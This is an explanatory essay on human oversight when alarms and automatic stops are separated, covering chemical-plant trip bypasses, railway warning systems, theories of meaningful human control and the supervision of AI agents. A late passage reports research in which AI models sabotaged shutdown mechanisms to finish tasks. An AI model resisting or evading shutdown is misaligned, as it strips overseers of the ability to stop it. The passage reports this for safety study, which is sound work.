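# Human oversight of automated systems when alarms are separated from the power to stop

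## Alarms, automatic stops and overrides

Human oversight of an automated system means assigning a person to watch it and intervene when needed. It depends on a warning that gives the person a reason to act and a stop that ends the danger. Many machines use separate sensors, wiring or software for the two, so a designer, a maintenance crew or habit can leave one working while the other does nothing. Chemical plants and railways have had this separation for decades, and it has reappeared in the supervision of AI agents, which are AI models that a program lets act in several steps with little supervision. In each field, it raises the question of whether the person overseeing the system still controls it.

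For example, a pump might fill a tank with solvent while a sensor measures the level. When the liquid passes a high mark, a horn sounds in the control room, and the operator should shut the inlet valve. If the liquid reaches a somewhat higher mark, which has its own sensor, a second valve closes automatically, whatever the operator is doing. The horn is an alarm, and the self-closing valve is an automatic stop, which engineers call a trip. A Honeywell (2017) slide about safety systems shows the same layers for any process value: normal behaviour at the bottom, then the level at which an operator acts, then the level at which the plant shuts itself down, and "Boom" at the top. The gap between the two marks is deliberate. PI Process Instrumentation's *A systemic approach to storage tank overfill protection* recommends alerting the operator to a high level with plenty of time left to correct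 it, because the automatic shutoff will probably disrupt the plant.

"Alarm" has a narrower meaning in engineering than in ordinary speech. *Alarm Management*, by the consultancy exida, explains the definition in the main industry standards, under which an alarm must be an audible or visible signal to the operator that indicates something abnormal and requires a timely response. A limit that only logs data is not an alarm, and neither is a light showing that a pump has stopped as expected.

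The main advantage of an automatic stop is that it works without anyone having to read an alarm. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assumes that in a well-designed system an operator will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training might reduce that to one in a hundred. These are planning assumptions, and a badly run control room could do much worse. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) likewise ranks a properly designed high-level shutoff above an operator who closes valves by hand. It describes a plant whose tanks had avoided overfilling only because the person who ordered the solvent never ordered more than would fill a tank to 85%, a limit nobody had written into a procedure.

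The OPC Foundation's *Terms and definitions*, part of a standard for exchanging plant data, defines acknowledgement as an "Operator action that confirms recognition of an Alarm". Acknowledging the alarm does not stop the level in the tank from rising, and the alarm remains active as long as the condition that triggered it persists. To end the danger, the operator needs a manual stop, a control that halts the machine independently of the automation, such as an emergency button that closes the valve without going through the plant's computer.

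### Bypass and human override

A bypass is a setting or action that prevents an automatic stop from working while the machine keeps running. For example, a technician bypasses a solvent tank's high-level trip by turning a key that prevents the trip from closing the valve. In a human override, a person countermands what the automation is doing or about to do. An operator overrides the filling program by closing the valve while the program is still set to add solvent.

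Engineers often call what the technician did an "override". The engineering site Instrumentation Tools lists override, defeat, disable, force, inhibit and muting as words for a bypass. It defines inhibiting as cutting the signal between the sensor and the stopping logic, and overriding as cutting that signal and putting a fixed value in its place. Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, a white paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, adds impairments and bridging to the list. This loose vocabulary confuses people reading about oversight, because "the operator had an override" may mean that the operator could stop the machine or could keep it from stopping.

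The technician's key and the operator's countermand differ in how much protection remains afterwards. The key removes a layer until somebody turns it back, while the countermand leaves every layer in place. The distinction is less clear when a person countermands a stop, which railways allow through a control on the driver's desk.

### Four ways to separate a warning from a stop

Suppose the technician has bypassed the trip to replace its sensor, and filling continues. Under IEC 61511, the main international standard for safety systems in process plants, a bypass blocks the stopping logic while readings and alarms still reach the operator, as Instrumentation Tools explains, and the valve stays in its normal position. The operator's screen may look much as it does on any other day. But the operator is now the last line of defence. Say that the trip would fail on one demand in a hundred (an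 illustrative figure) and the operator on one in ten. If the two failures are independent, both layers fail on

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

of the occasions when the level runs too high, or one in a thousand. With the trip bypassed it is one in ten, a hundred times worse. Independence is a generous assumption, too, since a sensor that served both layers would take them out together, and even separate layers can fail on the same day. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, according to Control Global's *Prevent Tank Farm Overfill Hazards*, the tank that overflowed had a level gauge and an independent high-level shutdown, and neither worked.

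The reverse arrangement is to silence the alarm and let the machine keep running. The OPC Foundation's *Alarms* distinguishes "shelving", in which an operator sets an alarm aside by hand, from "suppression", which the system does internally. Both have legitimate uses. For instance, HSE accepts suppressing a high alarm once the more serious high-high alarm has come in, or hiding alarms from equipment that is out of service, provided that somebody makes sure the alarms come back when they matter again. The effect of silencing an alarm depends on what other protection is working. If there is a working trip, the operator loses the early chance to act, and the first sign of trouble is the valve closing. Some tanks have no trip, so shelving one alarm can disable the entire protection. Emerson, which sells level instruments, describes such "manual overfill prevention systems", in which a sensor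 sounds an alarm and a person does the rest; plants have chosen them because they seem simpler and cost less at the start.

A person may also believe an alarm and still be unable to stop the action in time. The sensor maker APG, in *Response Time To Tank Level Alarms*, defines response time as the time left after the high-high alarm to stop the filling before the tank overflows. If a tank has 20 cubic metres of empty space above that mark and solvent flows in at 4 cubic metres a minute, the operator has five minutes. An operator who needs one minute to read and understand the alarm, four to walk to a hand valve and one more to turn it will be a minute too late, despite a correct alarm and a diligent response. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* therefore counts an alarm as protection against a major accident only if the chain runs from the sensor and annunciator,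 through the operator's response, to output equipment that the operator can work directly or indirectly. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, reaches much the same view from the study of AI in workplaces. He calls the powers of review and intervention inseparable, since a person who sees something going wrong has to be able to react.

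In the remaining arrangement, a single action both acknowledges the alarm and cancels the automatic stop. Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a horn in the cab when a train approaches a signal that is not green. According to the railway signalling reference *Automatic Warning System (AWS)*, if the driver does not acknowledge the horn within about two seconds, the system applies the brakes fully and keeps them on until the driver does. Pressing the button on the driver's desk in time prevents the braking and switches on a visual reminder, and the driver keeps manual control of the train.

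The system works well when a driver has fainted, because the brakes come on if the driver does not press the button. It is much weaker when a driver has learned to press the button without thinking. McLeod, Walker and Mills, in *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, surveyed 277 drivers, and 155 of them (56%) said they had at some time cancelled a warning "automatically", most of them only a few times. In a small sample of train recorder data, the driver was already pressing the button before the horn began on seven of eleven occasions, and on the others the response took 0.60 seconds on average. That sample covers a specific day, driver and route, so it cannot show how common the habit is. An early press also does not prove inattention, since the driver may have seen the equipment on the track ahead. The figures do suggest that the response is so well learned that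 pressing the button is, alone, poor evidence that the driver has read the signal.

After a train passed a red signal at Didcot in 2007, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2008) concluded that the most likely explanation included the driver cancelling two warnings in quick succession without checking the signal. In Queensland, the automatic warning system (AWS) gave the same sound for red as for yellow. The operator's own inquiry into a similar event there in January 2018 concluded that the driver had probably acknowledged the warning unconsciously (ATSB, *Design of the automatic warning system (AWS)*).

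McLeod and colleagues write that the driver "overrides" the brakes by acknowledging the warning. The word is accurate, because the driver has countermanded a stop, though perhaps without deciding to. The next warning will again lead to braking unless the driver acknowledges it. In March 2015, the crew of a steam train at Wootton Bassett, England, deliberately bypassed the system. According to Rail Technology Magazine (2016), the driver told the fireman to open the isolating cock to get round an AWS brake demand.

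### Why anyone separates them

Plants and railways have good reasons not to give every alarm an automatic stop that nobody can override. The most obvious is that stopping devices themselves break. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* divides their random failures into safe ones, which may halt a healthy process, and dangerous ones, which may keep the system from working when it is needed. Safe failures interrupt production, but dangerous ones can stay hidden until an emergency, so crews have to look for them with regular tests. Some tests on a running plant would trip it unless the crew bypassed the stop first. Bypassing the stop for testing therefore helps keep it reliable, but the plant has less protection during the test.

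Start-up is another reason to bypass a stop. Many stops trip at values that are abnormal in steady running but ordinary in the first few minutes. AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* gives the example of a safeguard that protects a pump against low flow. A pump that has just started has little or no flow, so a strict low-flow trip could shut it down at every attempt. One answer is a bypass that expires. Emerson's *DeltaV SIS* advertises start-up bypasses that the system removes once the process has reached normal operation.

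A false stop can be dangerous as well as costly and inconvenient. On 19 June 2026 a London-bound train ran into a stationary one near Elstow in Bedfordshire, and the driver of the moving train died. The Straits Times' *Driver killed in UK train collision passed red signal, say investigators* gives the initial finding that the train in front had stopped because a fault in its AWS had applied the brakes. White (2026), in *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire*, reports that the train behind passed a red signal at 58 mph, sped up, and braked only 10 seconds before the impact, which hurt over 160 people. The collision should not be classed as a case of reflexive acknowledgement, because in June the investigators could not yet comment on how the rear train's AWS had functioned or how its driver had responded to it. The false stop was also not the only cause, since there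 was a red signal between the trains. Still, a train that stops unexpectedly on an open line is a hazard to any train behind it, and a warning system that braked for every caution signal, with no driver override, would stop a great many trains.

### Approving and watching

Human oversight of automation can also refer to quite different jobs. Herrmann describes a warehouse where an AI component determines that an item needs reordering and a manager reviews the order before it proceeds. He also describes a car that parks itself while its driver watches and stops it when a group of small children comes near. The manager has to approve each order, so an order waits if the manager does nothing. The driver doesn't have to approve each movement, and the car keeps moving unless the driver intervenes.

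Watching therefore depends far more on alarms and stop controls than approving does. The manager's procedure has a built-in stop, as long as the manager actually reviews the orders. A manager who approves forty orders in a row without reading them has become like the train driver who presses the button out of habit and so lets the train keep running.

Requiring approval at every step has its own drawbacks, which grow with the speed of the system. According to EU guidelines that Herrmann cites, human intervention in every decision cycle may be neither possible nor desirable. He wants intervention to be an exception, and to be gentler than an emergency stop, making a temporary change after which the automation can resume. An operator who can pause the filling, look at the tank and carry on presumably has less reason to hesitate than one whose only option is to shut down the plant.

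Whether a particular watcher has control is something that one can check, at the tank with a stopwatch. Start the clock when the alarm sounds and add up the time to notice it, to decide, to reach a control that works, and for that control to take effect:

t(notice) + t(decide) + t(reach) + t(stop) < t(harm)

If the sum is larger than the time to the overflow, or if the chain has no working control in it, the person can only watch. Passing the test shows only that the person could stop the filling, and HSE's one-in-ten figure shows that people who could act sometimes do not. The check also has to be made for the operator on shift, who can't use a bypass key in an engineer's desk at home, and for the filling now under way. The same check applies to any machine with a person watching it, and it is passed if that person could stop the action in progress before the harm, assuming the warning is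 right.

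## Theories of what makes human control real

Philosophers have usually thought that human control requires more than enough time to halt a machine, because someone can sit at a screen with a working stop button and still have no real influence on what the machine does. This problem came out of the debate over autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven addressed it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), where they proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing.

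A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. When a good reason to stop arises, the system stops, or at least changes what it is doing. The tracing condition requires that, for whatever the system does, at least one person in the chain of design and use understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for what it does.

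In the solvent tank example, everyone involved has a strong reason not to flood the site, and a working trip makes the tank respond to that reason even if the operator is asleep. Once the technician turns the bypass key, the tank responds only if the operator acts by hand. The tracing condition can still be met, because the technician knew what the trip was for and can answer for having disabled it. But the technician may be at home by the time the level rises. Tracing can therefore identify a person responsible for a spill that nobody on site could prevent.

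A system can meet both conditions without anyone watching it. Having a person at the controls doesn't guarantee that it meets them, because when a train driver cancels a warning by reflex, the train no longer responds to the reason for the warning. The account is harder to apply when reasons conflict. A plant manager has reasons to keep production going, while the neighbours have reasons to want it stopped, so somebody has to decide whose reasons the tank should track before anyone can test whether it does so.

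### What an overseer needs

A more practical approach starts from the person on watch. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions for effective oversight from it. The overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would help. Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through with it. Fitting intentions here mean wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due.

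"On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight" (Sterz et al., 2024) holds that an overseer is effective if and only if they have enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit their role. The first three are also the paper's conditions for moral responsibility, hence its slogan "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". All of these come in degrees, and the paper deliberately leaves open how much is enough in a given job.

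The conditions help distinguish the ways a warning and a stop can be separated. If the tank's trip is bypassed, the operator can still close the inlet valve and so keeps causal power, but may lack knowledge of the bypass. An operator who thinks the trip is working may reasonably leave a high-level alarm for a minute to deal with something else. Silencing the alarm damages knowledge more directly, because nothing then prompts anyone to close the valve, even though it still works.

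A person loses causal power when an alarm comes too late, even if all the equipment works. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button, and note that extreme time pressure can also leave a person unable to act. A working hand valve is a pseudo-option if it takes six minutes to reach and close and the tank overflows five minutes after the alarm.

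The driver who acknowledges a warning and thereby cancels the brakes is the hardest case. The brakes work, the horn has sounded and the driver presumably wants to arrive safely, so only self-control is in question. Sterz and colleagues count reflexes as self-controlled in at least some cases, such as when an overseer slams a stop button milliseconds before a factory robot injures someone. If that was a decision, the driver's quick press seems to be one too, and a driver who cancels from habit might pass all four tests. They also mention a reading on which the overseer merely jolted and decided nothing, but then a person who prevented an injury fails the self-control test. Knowledge may distinguish the two cases better, because the factory overseer reacted to the danger, whereas the driver reacted to a horn without taking in the signal it referred to.

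People's sense of their own position seems to depend on the same conditions. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. These self-reports cannot establish who was responsible, but they suggest that a person put in charge of a machine they cannot affect may also stop feeling that they understand it.

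*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides causal power into two parts. "Oversight capability" is the person's authority, skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and coordination with others. "Intervention feasibility" is whether an action is available, whether it addresses the risk, how much time, effort and money it takes, and what harm it might cause. The operator with the distant hand valve has the capability, but the intervention is not feasible. If there is a quick shutoff on a panel that only an engineer may touch, the intervention is feasible, but the operator on shift lacks the capability. Training and permission fix a lack of capability but do not make an intervention feasible.

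Theories also differ in how they treat the cost of intervening. For Sterz and colleagues, using a stop button that would halt an entire production line for no reason is an unattractive but real option. Gaube and colleagues count the economic and reputational cost of intervening as part of feasibility. Both positions are defensible, but they have different implications after an accident. Suppose an operator hesitated because a false shutdown would have cost a day's production. The operator had the power to stop the plant, and the employer had made it expensive to use.

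Gaube and colleagues also distinguish overseers who watch in real time from those who look for patterns over days or weeks and those who enforce rules. The last two groups might catch a bypass that someone forgot to remove, even if no single shift noticed anything unusual. Gaube and colleagues tried their template for describing oversight on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This is evidence that the template helps people find gaps on paper, but these exercises could not show whether it reduces harm.

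### A formal version

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) try to define human "involvement" mathematically. They use the oracle machine, an idea from the theory of what computers can calculate. An oracle machine is a program that at certain points sends a question to an outside source, in this case a person, and continues with the answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results. The person may also answer with an emergency stop, which ends the computation with no result, but the possibility of stopping does not by itself make a query real.

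This gives three classes:

- In trivial monitoring, the machine consults the person but makes no real queries. The person can let it finish or halt it, and has no other influence on the result. In mathematical terms the machine computes a total function, with one fixed output for each input.
- In endpoint action, the machine makes exactly one real query and the answer is the output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction.
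- In involved interaction, there is more than one real query, possibly with no limit set in advance. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

Their example is a route planner, which can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the trip with the driver step by step. They call a machine that never consults anyone and that nobody can interrupt "human-out-of-the-loop", and they place it outside all three classes.

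"Trivial" is slightly misleading, because a trivial monitor can still halt the machine, which Chiodo and colleagues call a crucial safety role. This class includes the operator who can only shut the inlet valve. It also includes the train driver, if we consider only the horn and the button pressed in response. But the train brakes if its driver does nothing, while the tank keeps filling until the operator acts. This is perhaps the most important difference between them for safety, and the classification does not include it.

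The categories also don't account for time. In the formal model the oracle replies instantly, so the machine never runs while the person is thinking, whereas the process in a real tank continues. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge this, listing delayed notification and insufficient reaction time among the ways such arrangements fail in practice. But their classification still treats a person with a stop button at hand the same as a person who must cross the site to reach a valve, unless the second person is judged to be out of the loop.

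They argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because each real query reveals something about what the machine is doing and lets people apply their judgement. They also find that it makes responsibility harder to assign, since the result comes from a long exchange. The extra involvement seems worthwhile for planning a journey, but in an emergency, when a person may have only seconds to respond, a plain halt is probably a better design than a series of questions.

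### The time budget

Once a machine acts quickly, causal power comes down to the same sum as at the solvent tank, with seconds in place of minutes. Suppose that an AI agent pays invoices at a rate of 10 a second and starts sending money to the wrong account. A monitor raises an alert at once. The supervisor takes 6 seconds to notice it, 18 to judge whether it is real and 8 to reach the control, and the system takes another 4 to halt. These figures are invented, but they are not unkind to the supervisor. The agent then makes

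10 × (6 + 18 + 8 + 4) = 360

payments between the alert and the halt. If even one wrong payment is unacceptable, the supervisor never had control of the outcome. If the firm can absorb 50, the whole chain has to take no more than five seconds, which is less than the supervisor needs merely to notice the alert.

Alerts also tend to arrive after the trouble has begun. If a system makes r wrong payments per second, the alert lags by d seconds, and the halt comes T seconds after the alert, the total number of wrong payments is r × (d + T). At 10 wrong payments per second and 36 seconds from alert to halt, a lag of 14 seconds would raise the total from 360 to 500.

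Slowing the agent or delaying its payments is a more promising fix than telling the supervisor to hurry. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) points out that no rule can shorten the time physics requires for a train to brake, but rules can limit speed and keep trains far enough apart to stop in time. Slowing the payments agent to about 1.4 payments a second would keep the total near 50 with a 36-second chain and no lag. The firm could instead hold every payment for a minute before releasing it. All 500 would then still be in the queue when the supervisor halted the agent, and none would go out as long as the halt also covered the queue.

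A third option is to let the monitor pause the agent. If pausing took a fifth of a second, the agent would make two payments after the alert. The supervisor would still have to judge whether the alert was justified, but would do so after the stop, and could take an hour instead of 18 seconds without allowing more payments.

Even a good early warning may leave a person too little time to act. Perez cites *SafetyDrift* (2026), in which Dhodapkar and Pishori tested a monitor that predicts when an AI agent is drifting towards a violation. It detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. If each step takes a minute, the average warning is 222 seconds, and the supervisor with the 36-second chain has plenty of time. With the same monitor and two-second steps, the average warning is 7.4 seconds and the supervisor is too late. The average also hides the shorter warnings, which matter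 here because they leave the least time to act.

### Why watching is a poor job for people

The budget so far treats noticing and judging as fixed quantities, like a valve's closing time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic reasons for doubting this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, and then leave people the parts the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator typically has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

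People are poorly suited to both monitoring automation and taking over from it. Experiments had already shown that attention fades when very little happens, so designers add an alarm to detect problems. Bainbridge then asked who would notice if the alarm itself stopped working. Taking over is difficult because skills decline without practice, and an operator whose automation has worked well for years has had little practice. Yet the operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the work requires more skill than usual.

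An operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who responds to an alarm after hours of inactivity has to work this out while the tank fills. So t(decide) depends on what the operator was doing before the alarm, and a drill in which everyone expects the alarm will probably underestimate it.

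Requiring people to check everything does not ensure real control. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test individually, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with more selective approaches, such as learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops recorded people's experience of the task, so the results don't show which approach caught the most errors. But Faas and colleagues make a reasonable case that oversight jobs should be designed with motivation in mind, because an overseer who has stopped caring no longer has fitting intentions.

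Sterz and colleagues add that it can be rational to let attention drift. If a system almost never fails, a person with other work to do gains little by watching it. When inattention has no consequences for a long time, people develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". On this view, people become worse at overseeing automation as it improves, and urging them to concentrate will have a limited effect.

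### Does the stop need a person?

The accounts discussed so far agree that a person without causal power is not overseeing the system. Sterz and colleagues say that a "mere observer" could only watch the risk materialise. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control", where the overseer is given responsibility without the means to prevent harm. The natural conclusion is that the overseer needs a better way to stop the system.

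Perez, a law professor, thinks oversight is the wrong starting point because it requires a human even where the human is the least reliable part of the system. The safest machine may be one that stops itself and only then summons a person, or even overrules the person. He would design the stop first, by answering four questions: what can be halted, how quickly, and with what side effects; who may halt it, and against whose objection; what evidence is enough to justify a halt; and whose knowledge counts in deciding whether that evidence exists.

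Perez calls these technical affordances, interruption authority, epistemic triggers and epistemic standing. The last two are easy to confuse. In the solvent plant, the trigger might be the level passing the high mark. Standing concerns whether anyone will act on the word of a delivery driver who sees solvent coming out of a vent while the gauge reads normal. Perez's own example is a connected oven that overheats under an AI agent's control when the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. The child can see the fire but has neither the permission nor a physical switch to stop the oven.

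Even a stop that does well on all four questions can go unused. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston caught a man's clothing, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Anyone there could have stopped the escalator without special knowledge, but nobody had given those riders the job, so the case is imperfect evidence about oversight. Perez's figure for pilots is better evidence. Only about 3% of unstable landing approaches end in the go-around that the rules require, although pilots have the training, the authority and the controls to perform one. The figure does not show how many of the other 97% ended badly, and some of those pilots may have judged the risk correctly. But it does show that people can rarely make a mandatory stop when the decision is left to them.

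Perez's example of a machine that overrules people is flight software that takes control when it calculates that the aircraft is leaving its safe range. He takes it from *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), by the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, but they present such authority mainly as a danger. They are concerned about "literal-minded" automation, which acts correctly for the world in its model when the actual world is different. For example, a sensor wrongly reports that the nose is too high, and the software pushes it down. The system is wrong, strong because it has the authority to act, and silent because the crew cannot easily see what it is doing or why.

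This limits Perez's argument without refuting it. An automatic stop is a good choice if the measurement is reliable and stopping leaves the system in a safe state. Closing the inlet valve on a storage tank usually does. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, and Perez himself points out that cutting power to a chemical reactor can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. In such cases the automation needs a procedure for what happens next, and someone must be able to correct it when its information is wrong.

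The two sides also partly answer different questions, since Sterz and colleagues define when a person is effective at oversight, while Perez asks when the danger stops. Sterz and colleagues take risk reduction as the main goal of oversight, which gives them a reason to prefer an automatic stop wherever it reduces risk more than a person would. The person would still do the work that a threshold does badly, such as recognising that a sensor is wrong or that a permitted action would be unfair to someone.

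Herrmann sorts temporary interventions, which fall between watching a system and pressing its emergency button, into levels. At the simplest level, the user pauses the process. At the next, the user takes detailed control for a while, and at a third, the user temporarily changes a threshold or rule. He insists that the return to normal be automatic and visible so that nobody can forget to switch back, a safeguard that a bypass key lacks.

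Changing a threshold needs care, however. Herrmann describes a plant operator who, with a spare pump ready, deliberately ignores an AI system's warning that a pump will fail, or raises its warning threshold, to learn how reliable the predictions are. Without the spare, this would be hard to distinguish from disabling an alarm because it was annoying. Finer interventions also take time, so a person could realistically pause an agent making 10 payments a second but not control it step by step.

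All of these stops assume that the machine will not work against them. Perez thinks that AI agents break this assumption, and some theory supports him. Orseau and Armstrong showed in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that a system that learns from rewards can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid or seek them, and that only some learning methods can be made safe against this. Thornley proved in *The Shutdown Problem* (2025) that agents meeting fairly modest conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

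Perez reports experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models over more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was moved into the system prompt, which ranks above the user's messages. These situations were contrived. In a benchmark of realistic and harmless tasks, the corresponding rate of misbehaviour was about 16%, and Perez concedes that nobody has base rates from real use.

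His remedy is to place the stop outside the model. A model can only produce output, and a program has to turn that output into a payment or a deleted file. The program is conventional software, so a person can halt it by revoking its passwords, closing its account or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces. This seems right if the agent has no access to those controls and nothing else is still running. Perez notes that a developer, a customer and a cloud provider may each be able to stop part of an agent system while none can stop all of it. A supervisor who revokes the payments agent's password stops new payments from that account, but would still need to find any tasks the agent had already passed to another system.

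## How safety engineers separate an alarm from an automatic stop

Chemical plants have a much older counterpart to the stop outside the model that Perez proposes for AI agents. A control computer, called the basic process control system, runs the process, and a separate safety instrumented system shuts the process down if a measurement crosses a limit. Alarms typically come from the control computer, so the warning and the stop may be on different equipment even when no one has bypassed anything. The IEC 61511 standard lets a plant keep running with the stop switched off, under conditions that mostly concern the people left in charge.

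### From the sensor to the valve

The solvent tank's automatic stop has three parts. A sensor detects liquid at the upper mark, a logic solver (a dedicated computer or a set of relays) checks whether the sensor's signal meets the condition for a stop, and the inlet valve closes if it does. Engineers call the valve a final element because it acts on the process. If any of the three parts fails, solvent keeps flowing into the tank.

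Training notes from TTE, a technical training provider, describe a simple version built from relays, which are electrically operated switches. Each sensor has its own relay with two sets of contacts. One set controls the alarm, and the other is a link in a chain that leads to the final trip relay. The links are in series, so one open link trips the whole system. When the tank's sensor detects a high level, its relay switches off, the alarm sounds, the chain opens and the valve closes.

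Suppose the technician connects a short wire across the second set of contacts. When the level is high, the relay still releases and the alarm still sounds, but current flows through the wire and the valve stays open. In a programmable system, a software setting does the same job, usually at the same point, between the sensor's reading and the stopping logic. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the second edition of the main part of the standard, defines a bypass more broadly, as any action or facility that keeps all or part of the safety system from working. This includes holding the valve itself open.

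Where a technician bypasses an automatic stop determines which other stops the operator still has. If the technician bypasses only the level sensor, a pressure sensor can still trip the same valve. But if the technician holds the signal to the valve constant, every trip that relies on that valve stops working, and the manual stop might too if it uses the same wire.

The engineering consultancy Kenexis describes several ways to build a bypass. The simplest is a separate key switch for each sensor, but a large plant needs many of them. Plants commonly use a software switch on the operator's screen that works only while a hardware "enable" key is turned on. The key prevents a faulty message from the control computer from bypassing a trip on its own, unless someone has left the key on. In a more elaborate design, the two computers must exchange a request, a query and a confirmation before the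 bypass takes effect.

### Running with the stop switched off

Under the 2016 edition, a plant may keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. A compensating measure is a planned, documented and temporary way of managing the risk while the safety system is degraded, such as posting someone to watch the level. Instrumentation Tools' *Safety Bypass and Override* quotes the other main conditions. Somebody must authorise and log each bypass, and the plant must indicate when one is active. Operators must also have procedures that cover what to do before and during the bypass, what to do before removing it, and the maximum time it may last.

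*The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016) lists the time limit among the standard's 2016 additions, along with an explicit duty to provide compensating measures during repair or testing and a clause on keeping spare parts in stock. Engineers often assume that a repair will take eight hours, which Derbyshire considers overly optimistic. A missing part can leave a trip in bypass for a long time.

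The most important provision for human oversight is clause 11.7.3.2, under which bypasses "should be installed such that alarms and manual shutdown facilities are not disabled". The same sentence appears in the 2003 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces in full. The standard therefore lets a plant separate the alarm from the automatic stop on the understanding that a person can still stop it.

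This protection is a little weaker than it sounds because the clause says "should", which in standards marks a recommendation, while "shall" marks a requirement. Instrumentation Tools therefore overstates the clause when it writes that manual shutdown "shall not be disabled". Another clause does use "shall" to require a manual means of working the final elements, such as an emergency push button, that is independent of the logic solver. However, the designers can specify otherwise in the plant's safety requirements.

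The button is independent of the logic solver, so it can close the inlet valve even if the solver has crashed. It doesn't help if the valve is stuck, and it may be too far away for an operator to reach in time. The 2003 edition requires designers to state how quickly the safety system must bring the process to a safe state. That figure need not include the time an operator takes to interpret an alarm and cross a control room, so someone has to repeat the stopwatch check for each bypass.

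The 2003 edition also requires plants to train operators in what each trip protects against, when to use the bypass switches, and when to use the manual shutdown. An operator who doesn't know which accident a trip prevents would have trouble judging whether the measures that compensate for bypassing it are adequate.

### What this looks like at a refinery

Deshpande's *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* describes the bypass procedure at TOTAL's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, using the example of a gasoline tank. About once in ten years somebody routes fuel to the wrong tank, and the resulting fire could kill one person on site. A high-level alarm and an automatic stop protect against this. If the stop appears faulty, the operator must first verify that the instrument has failed and that the level isn't really high. The refinery forbids bypassing during any upset of unknown cause.

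While the bypass is active, the operator checks that the fuel is going to the right tank, that the batch will fit in the remaining space, and that the level is rising as expected from the flow. The operator watches the level continuously and stops the filling if a level instrument shows a fault. A supervisor signs a form for these measures, and it stays posted at the control panel. The bypass can last up to 60 hours, or five shifts. After that, the refinery must either authorise extended use or adopt a long-term strategy that provides equivalent protection.

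The refinery replaced its paper forms with electronic ones because the control-room operator, the shift supervisor and the outside operator could each have a copy showing a different status. An outside operator who wrongly believes the trip is back in service may feel free to do something else. Deshpande gives no figures on accidents or bypass hours before and after the change, so the case shows how a site can apply the rules but gives little evidence of how much safer they made it.

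Most of these measures also add work for the operator who was already supposed to answer the alarm. Under the 2003 edition, when a safety function with no backup is faulty, the additional measures must reduce risk during the repair at least as much as the working system would have. If the stop fails once in a hundred demands, the measures can't fail more often than that. Going by HSE's planning figures for operators, human checks alone will rarely meet this requirement. The 2016 clause that Instrumentation Tools quotes requires only "adequate risk reduction", which leaves more room for judgement.

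The 2003 edition adds a condition when the measures depend on an operator acting on an alarm, for example by closing a valve. The alarm then counts as part of the safety system, so it must be independent of the ordinary control computer. A plant can therefore use an existing alarm in place of the missing trip only if the alarm meets this requirement.

### How much credit an alarm gets

Engineers rate a protection by its risk reduction factor, which is how many times rarer it makes an accident. A protection that fails one time in ten has a factor of 10. HSE uses this factor to divide the alarms that protect against major accidents into two classes. In the ordinary class, a plant may claim a factor of up to 10 for the alarm and the operator's response together. If the plant claims more, HSE treats the whole chain, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system that must meet the full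 rules of IEC 61511. The Singapore Ministry of Manpower's *Guidelines on Safety Instrumented Systems in Major Hazards Installations* (2020) sets the same threshold for instrumented safety functions.

For the ordinary class, HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* calls for competent staff, a clear specification, regular inspection and testing, and a safety function that is independent of the control function wherever that is reasonably practicable. Above a factor of 10, engineers must also calculate the probability that the function fails when needed, including dangerous failures of the human response.

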